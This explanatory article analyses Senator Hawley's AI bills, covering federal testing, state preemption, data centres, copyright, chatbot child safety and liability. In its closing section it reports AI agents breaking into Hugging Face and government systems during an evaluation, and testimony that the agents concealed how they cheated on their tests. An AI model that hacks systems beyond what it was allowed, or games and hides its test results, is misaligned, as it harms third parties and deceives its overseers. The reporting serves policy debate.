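The bill requires testing by the Energy Department but not its approval, although Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, described it as requiring "testing and approval". A developer that took part and gave the department what it asked for could legally release a system that did badly in the tests. This is much milder than the licences Hawley proposed in 2023, and closer to the word "inspect" in his speech.

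The programme could lead to stronger controls, though, because the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including certification and licensing rules. The programme would also develop options for dealing with superintelligence if it seemed likely, including "potential nationalization". That is a remarkable phrase in a Republican senator's bill, although it doesn't commit the government to any action.

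The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident", which includes loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, use as a weapon by an adversary, and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators. Some of these definitions are broad. Loss of control includes any behaviour contrary to an operator's instructions, so a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French would technically count.

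The list also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The mention of labor markets reflects Hawley's concern for workers in a bill that is mostly about security. A laboratory can test whether a model will help with a cyberattack, but it can't test the model's effect on employment, which depends on the model's price, how many employers adopt it, and whether they use it to cut staff or to do more work. The department could measure which jobs a system can do, but that wouldn't be enough to predict unemployment.

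The most practical objection is delay. The bill sets no deadline for the department to finish its tests or stop asking for material, so a slow or hostile official could hold up a release for months. Congress could largely fix this by setting a time limit. Security is harder to fix, because the government would hold model weights from every leading American company. These would be an obvious target for foreign spies, and the bill sets no rules for protecting them.

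By June 2026 the bill had not moved beyond its referral to the Commerce Committee, according to *S. 2938* on the bill tracker LegisLetter. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, favours light regulation of AI. In September Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to ask for a vote, as Solender (2026) reported for Axios in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had just warned publicly about the dangers of their companies' products. The senators pointed to swarms of AI agents that had hacked public websites, and wrote that "industry-led evaluations are not enough."

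They apparently had in mind a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR described the case in August. The case supports outside testing, but it also shows a gap in the bill. The ban covers only systems that a developer makes available outside its own custody, and OpenAI was running these agents in its own evaluation. The duty to take part in government testing could have applied, because it begins before release, but nothing in the bill would have stopped OpenAI from running the agents in the meantime.

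House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Trump went further on Truth Social. He called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, and argued that strong regulation would bankrupt the industry while China did nothing to restrain its own. He later softened his position, and Reuters reported in November that he did not mind "guardrails" so long as they didn't leave the country far behind China.

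The argument about China counts somewhat against Hawley's bill. American developers would need to comply before releasing a system at home or abroad, while a Chinese company could sell to the rest of the world without submitting anything. How much this matters depends mostly on how long the tests take. A delay of a few weeks would be worth it to find a serious flaw, but an open-ended review might not be.

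Trump's Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models before release. In August, Sen. Mark Warner and four other Senate Democrats complained in a letter that the government's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Their complaint is partisan, but it suggests that companies still face uncertainty under voluntary review.

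### State laws and the Republican split

Hawley's last proposal was to let states regulate AI. In May 2025 the House had passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws specific to AI. Senate Republicans rewrote the clause to tie it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz, then abandoned it because she feared it would still weaken protections for children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

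Hawley's claim that the ban was "nearly adopted" had some basis despite that lopsided vote. The House had already passed the ban, and the deal with Blackburn collapsed only the day before the Senate voted. The result also understated support for the ban, because even Cruz, its main backer in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was certain to lose.

Supporters of a ban tried again within months. In an executive order in December 2025, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so he also asked for a bill that would. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state laws that placed undue burdens on AI and stop states from regulating how companies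 develop it. States would keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and to decide where data centres may be built.

There is a good argument for one national rule. A company usually offers the same model in every state, and fifty sets of requirements would be hardest on small firms with few lawyers. A large state such as California could also set policy for people in Missouri, who have no vote there. Driverless trucks, for example, cross state lines. Don Burnette, chief executive of the trucking company Kodiak AI, praised the House highway bill for replacing a "patchwork" of state rules with a single standard.

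Hawley replied that Congress wanted to remove the states' rules without writing its own. He asked that states be free to act "while Congress gets its act together", and accused conservatives of destroying the federalism they claim to cherish "in the name of Big Tech". States have since passed rules on AI layoffs while his own bill on the subject has remained in committee, which supports his point about timing.

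His federalism has limits, however. A national rule that only humans may drive would override every state that allows driverless taxis. He defends states' freedom to be stricter than Washington, but not their freedom to be more permissive. That position is coherent, and Congress often sets minimum standards this way.

Some other Republicans in Congress also want AI rules, and are closer to Hawley's position than the party's leaders are. Solender reported that Jay Obernolte of California has promoted a comprehensive AI bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, and that Nathaniel Moran of Texas has joined the Democrat Ted Lieu on a bill to require a human-operated "kill switch".

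### The turn to data centres

The speech contains no policy on data centres, the buildings full of computers that companies use to train and run AI, but they became one of Hawley's main subjects during 2026. In his Free Press op-ed, he named jobs, safety and data centres as the three questions of the day, and wrote of people who felt they were "being handed the bill" for the industry's future.

In February 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GRID Act, which would protect households from higher electricity prices by making large new data centres get their power from outside the public grid. Existing ones would have ten years to do the same. This could waste money if each company built its own power plant and backup supply instead of sharing the grid's.

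In November 2026 Hawley called for a moratorium on data centres. This went well beyond the speech, in which he said AI could make workers more productive. A shortage of computing power would hold back the systems that help workers as well as those that replace them.

Trump, by contrast, wants more data centres built. In his September post he called AI and data centres the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History" and complained that Google was looking to build in Finland because American permits were too hard to get. A national moratorium could send more construction abroad. It would also overrule towns and states that want data centres, which is hard to reconcile with Hawley's complaint that Washington was overriding the states on AI.

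## How would Hawley make AI companies answer for harm, and how far has he got?

Hawley would make AI companies answer for harm mainly by letting people sue them. Since July 2025 he has backed bills on training data, unsafe AI products, chatbots for children, and hacking by AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. None had become law by December 2026. The chatbot bill has gone furthest, winning a unanimous committee vote.

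### Data and copyright

Before the speech, on July 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a hearing on how AI companies use copyrighted books to train their models, which he called "the largest IP theft in American history". According to IPWatchdog's *Hawley-Blumenthal Bill Aims to Rein in AI Companies’ Use of Copyrighted Works*, one witness wanted the courts to decide how to balance the interests of authors and AI companies. Hawley disagreed, citing emails from a lawsuit that authors had brought against Meta as evidence that the companies knew they were breaking the law. He said "we need to change the law" if it did nothing for an author like the novelist David Baldacci, who testified that day.

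Existing law did less than Hawley wanted. It gave authors a remedy for piracy, but a much weaker one for AI training itself. AI companies rely on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, and in June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco accepted that defence for training. One ruled for Meta but suggested that authors with better evidence of lost sales could win. The other found that Anthropic could lawfully train on books but not keep a library of pirated ones, and Anthropic agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement the day after Hawley's speech.

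Hawley gave no source for his claim that AI models had trained on enough copyrighted work to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. The claim can't be right as a count of items. Blaze Media noted that the library held roughly 178 million items in 2023, so 22 such libraries would hold about 3.9 billion. By comparison, Google estimated in 2010 that the world had published about 130 million different books.

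The claim makes more sense as a measure of computer storage. By a common rule of thumb, the library's printed books come to about 10 terabytes of plain text, so 22 libraries would be 220 terabytes. Authors suing Meta accused it of downloading more than 80 terabytes of pirated material through one website, so one or more companies could plausibly have downloaded 220. But scanned pages take up far more space than plain text, and pirate collections contain many duplicates. If the figure came from a calculation like this, the number of separate works would be far smaller than 22 libraries' worth.

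Five days after the hearing, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act (S. 2367). The bill would give people a right to sue over their data but would not make the data their property, which Hawley later called for in the speech. A person could sue a company that used their "covered data" without first getting their clear and informed consent. The company would have to name any third party that would receive the data, separately from its privacy policy. A successful plaintiff could recover the greatest of their actual losses, three times the company's profits from their data, or $1,000, plus punitive damages and legal fees.

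The bill would also cancel any agreement people made before a dispute to settle such claims by arbitration, a private process without a judge or jury. They could join class actions even if they had signed an agreement not to, which matters because few people would pay a lawyer to pursue a $1,000 claim alone.

National Law Review's *Senators Introduce Legislation to Curb Use of Personal Data and Copyrighted Works* (2025) concluded that the bill would make the fair-use defence "meaningless". The bill would create a separate claim based on consent, so a company could persuade a judge that its training was fair use under copyright law and still lose on the new claim. Authors could sue without first registering their copyright, which they must normally do now.

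The bill's main weakness is its breadth. On the widest reading, covered data includes browsing history and device identifiers as well as books. If ten million people proved that a company had trained on their browsing records without consent, the minimum damages would be $10 billion. The bill would also affect more than AI companies. In *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech* (2025), Senator Hawley's office described a right to sue "any person or company" that uses copyrighted work without consent. Taken literally, that could include a critic who quotes from a novel, which fair use now protects. Congress could fix this with exceptions, but it has not taken the bill up. The tracking site wtfvote.us, in *AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act* (2025), lists no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee.

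### Chatbots and children

Hawley began investigating Meta's chatbots after Reuters revealed an internal document setting out rules for them. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the passages allowing romantic conversations with children mistaken and said it had removed them. The document shows what the rules permitted, but not how often the chatbots had such conversations with children. Hawley doesn't appear to have published any findings on this.

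Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that its product caused his death. It says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke the company's terms of use. No court appears to have decided which account is right.

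An earlier case, brought by Megan Garcia, got further. Her son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024, aged 14, after spending hours a day with a Character.AI chatbot, which told him to "come home" in their last conversation. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory Regime* predicted that the Garcia and Raine cases would clarify whether AI companies owe their users a duty of care. Garcia's case will no longer clarify this, because the company agreed in January 2026 to settle it.

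Garcia and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired on September 16, 2025, twelve days after the speech. A third parent, from Texas, testified anonymously that her son had harmed himself after using Character.AI. She said the company had tried to force her into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at 15, which capped its liability at $100. Three cases can't show how common such harm is, but her account explains why Hawley cares so much about access to the courts.

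At the end of that month, Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act (S. 2937), which would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Hawley said that parents can sue the maker of a faulty toy car that hurts their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

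A sponsors' summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, lists four grounds for suing a developer:

- **Defective design**, such as a chatbot that keeps a suicidal user talking when it could have directed them to help.
- **Failure to warn** of a danger the company should have disclosed.
- **Breach of an express warranty**, such as a false promise that an app is safe for teenagers.
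- **An unreasonably dangerous or defective product**, for which ordinary product law imposes strict liability.

Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General could sue. A deployer, meaning a business or person that uses someone else's AI system, would be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. For example, a school that bought a tutoring chatbot and used it as intended would not be liable, but a company that removed the chatbot's safety filters might be.

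The bill's definition of harm goes beyond physical injury. Reason quoted language covering mental anguish, emotional distress and a "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. The harm a chatbot does is often emotional, but there could be long arguments over what counts as distortion. Reason also objected that companies would spend time and money on making their tools safer instead of keeping America's lead in AI. Getting companies to spend on safety is part of the purpose of product liability, though vague standards can also make them withdraw useful features. The bill has not become law, and there is no sign of a vote on it.

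### The GUARD Act

Hawley has had more success with the GUARD Act (S. 3062), which he introduced with Blumenthal and others on October 28, 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved an amended version 22–0 on April 30, 2026. According to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee Unanimously* (2026), the bill would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require all chatbots to tell every user that they are neither human nor licensed professionals. Companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

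To enforce the ban, companies would have to check the age of every user, including adults. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI companions* reported that users would need to provide identification, biometric data or financial data each time they talked to a companion. It put the maximum fine at $100,000 per violation, though other accounts of the amended bill put it higher.

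The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argued that companies facing such fines "won't parse small distinctions" and would shut minors out altogether. The bill defines a chatbot as any system whose answers aren't "fully predetermined", which includes homework helpers and customer service tools. The ban applies only to companions, but these are hard to distinguish from other chatbots. Adam Raine, whose case the bill's supporters cite most often, first used ChatGPT, a general-purpose assistant, for schoolwork. A ban that excluded ChatGPT would miss his case, but extending it to every chatbot that comforts a lonely student would cover most chatbots.

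The privacy objection is also serious. Hackers can steal the records that age checks create. In October 2025, the chat service Discord said a breach might have exposed the identity documents of about 70,000 users.

Hawley and his cosponsors reply that the danger to children justifies a clear rule. In *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Hawley's office, he said that more than 70 percent of American children were using "these AI products". Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, said nearly 70 percent of teenagers were turning to chatbots as a substitute for friendship. Both seem to overstate a 2025 survey by the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which found that 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion at least once, but only about a third, still a large number, used one for social interaction or relationships.

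*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026) argues for parental controls, transparency and targeted safeguards instead of age checks and blanket bans. Parental controls would protect privacy better, but they depend on parents knowing what their children are using. Several parents who testified said they hadn't known.

The courts might also reject part of the bill. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic websites check users' ages, which helps the case for Hawley's rules on sexual content. But in 2011 it struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to children, because minors have free-speech rights too. A ban on friendly conversation with a machine looks closer to the video game ban.

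The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the GUARD Act. In August 2026 another Senate committee approved four other child-safety proposals, some of which cover chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that these conflict with a House-passed package that several senators called "toothless". The GUARD Act now has to compete with both the Senate proposals and the House package.

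Character.AI acted before Congress did. The day after Hawley introduced the bill, the company announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It was also facing several lawsuits, so the bill probably wasn't the only reason.

### What a family could do in court

Suppose a 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot for months, stops seeing friends, and ends up in hospital after hurting himself. The chat records show that the chatbot encouraged him. His parents' position would depend on which law applied:

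| | Existing law | AI LEAD Act | Section 230 repealed, nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can sue** | The family, and state attorneys general under consumer laws | The family, groups of users, and state and federal attorneys general | The same people as under existing law |
| **What they must prove** | Carelessness or a defect, and that it caused the harm; for product claims, also that a chatbot is a product | One of the four grounds, and that it caused the harm | The same things as under existing law |
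| **Defences left** | Section 230, free speech, other causes of the harm, an arbitration clause | Free speech, other causes, and perhaps Section 230 and arbitration | Free speech, other causes, an arbitration clause |

The AI LEAD Act would help this family most by settling that a chatbot is a product. Companies can currently argue that it is a service, or a form of speech, to which product law doesn't apply. The Florida judge in Garcia's case accepted that Character.AI was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but other courts don't have to follow that ruling. The bill would leave open the hardest question, whether the chatbot caused the harm. A teenager who spends all night with a chatbot may already be depressed, and the company's lawyers would look for other explanations in his medical and school records.

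Repealing Section 230 would remove one defence but give the family no new claim. Lawyers disagree about whether AI companies have that defence. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided, so it doesn't protect a company that is even partly responsible for creating the information.

A chatbot composes its own sentences, so the simplest reading of Section 230 is that the chatbot's maker helped create them and gets no protection. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested this during a Supreme Court argument in 2023, and Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it wasn't meant to cover such output. The opposing argument is that a model derives its answers from other people's writing and responds to the user's own prompts. Courts have protected search engines that display extracts from other websites, and a chatbot that summarises a web page does something similar. That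 argument is much weaker for the teenager's companion chatbot, whose encouragement didn't come from any particular website.

Congress could settle the question without a full repeal. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in 2023 to deny Section 230 protection to generative AI, but Ted Cruz blocked Hawley's attempt to pass it that December. Full repeal would also affect businesses such as restaurant review sites, which could be sued over every angry customer's accusation and might respond by deleting honest complaints. Hawley wants full repeal because of social media as well as AI, but the narrower bill would help the family in this example just as much.

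The arbitration clause could stop their case before any of these questions arose. On November 16, 2026, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to let families sue over harm from technology products even if they had agreed to arbitration in the terms of service. CBS News' *Hawley, Durbin introduce Roblox safety bill ahead of first-ever congressional hearing* linked the bill to concerns about Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, but it would have helped the mother from Texas too. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper for a small refund dispute, but it suits a serious injury less well because the family loses its right to a jury and other parents may never hear about the case.

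### AI agents that break into computers

A harder problem arose in 2026, when AI agents began breaking into other organisations' computers without any person telling them to. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI disclosed that its models had also accessed American and Australian government systems. Hawley held a hearing on these incidents on September 30, as chairman of a Homeland Security subcommittee. Chris Painter, the president of METR, testified that the agents had spent days trying to conceal how they cheated on their tests, and he called the Hugging Face break-in "just an offshoot" of that effort (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

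Hawley said he had invited Sam Altman to the hearing, but Altman declined. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) quoted an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the invitation had arrived only the previous Friday. At the White House the day before the hearing, AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments, which Trump called "morally binding". Hawley wanted a legal duty, saying, "If you break it, you pay for it."

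Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, explained why criminal law makes this difficult. He said the published reports on OpenAI's agents would read like an indictment containing a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". But the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly or intentionally broke in. No employee had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and it is hard to convict a company of an intention that none of its people had.

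Lawyers disagree about how far this protects the companies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, who would not look to bring charges under current law. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer specialising in AI, argued that a company can't plead ignorance after the second or third such incident. Kajunju has a point about what companies now know, but knowing that an agent might break in somewhere is closer to recklessness (knowingly taking a serious risk) than to intending a particular break-in.

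Hawley and Murphy chose that idea for their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on October 1. Hawley planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* ("US senators push AI agent liability bill to guard against malicious automated attacks"), described the terms for the Taiwanese site Yam News. An operator who knew that an agent would recklessly cause hacking damage would face criminal and civil liability. A developer that knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could both bring cases.

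The phrase "should have known" makes the developer's standard stricter than recklessness, because it covers a company that failed to notice the danger. That is a normal basis for damages but an unusually low bar for a crime, especially since Murphy said that executives could go to prison. The sponsors could address this by keeping "should have known" for civil cases and requiring actual knowledge for criminal ones.

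Ohm would go further on compensation. He told the senators that state law on negligence and product liability might already cover these incidents. But he told the news site Tech Policy Press that relying on existing law would produce "a lot of confusing case law", and that he would prefer a clearer statute. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm proposed letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability for serious injury or death, and Liu reported that he would extend it to damage to critical infrastructure.

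Strict liability would make a large practical difference. Hawley gave the example of an agent that crashes a hospital's emergency room. Under his bill, an injured patient who sued the developer would probably need the company's internal records to show what it knew and which safeguards it left out. Under strict liability, the patient would need to prove only that the agent caused the injury. But even a very careful developer would have to pay, which could discourage companies from releasing models that anyone can download and modify. Congress could reduce that problem by making whoever ran the agent pay first.

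It isn't clear whether Hawley and Murphy have formally introduced the bill. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had, but LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to do so. The group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology is testing existing law. It sued OpenAI on September 29 under California's computer-access statute, seeking a court order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI says the suit is "completely without merit".
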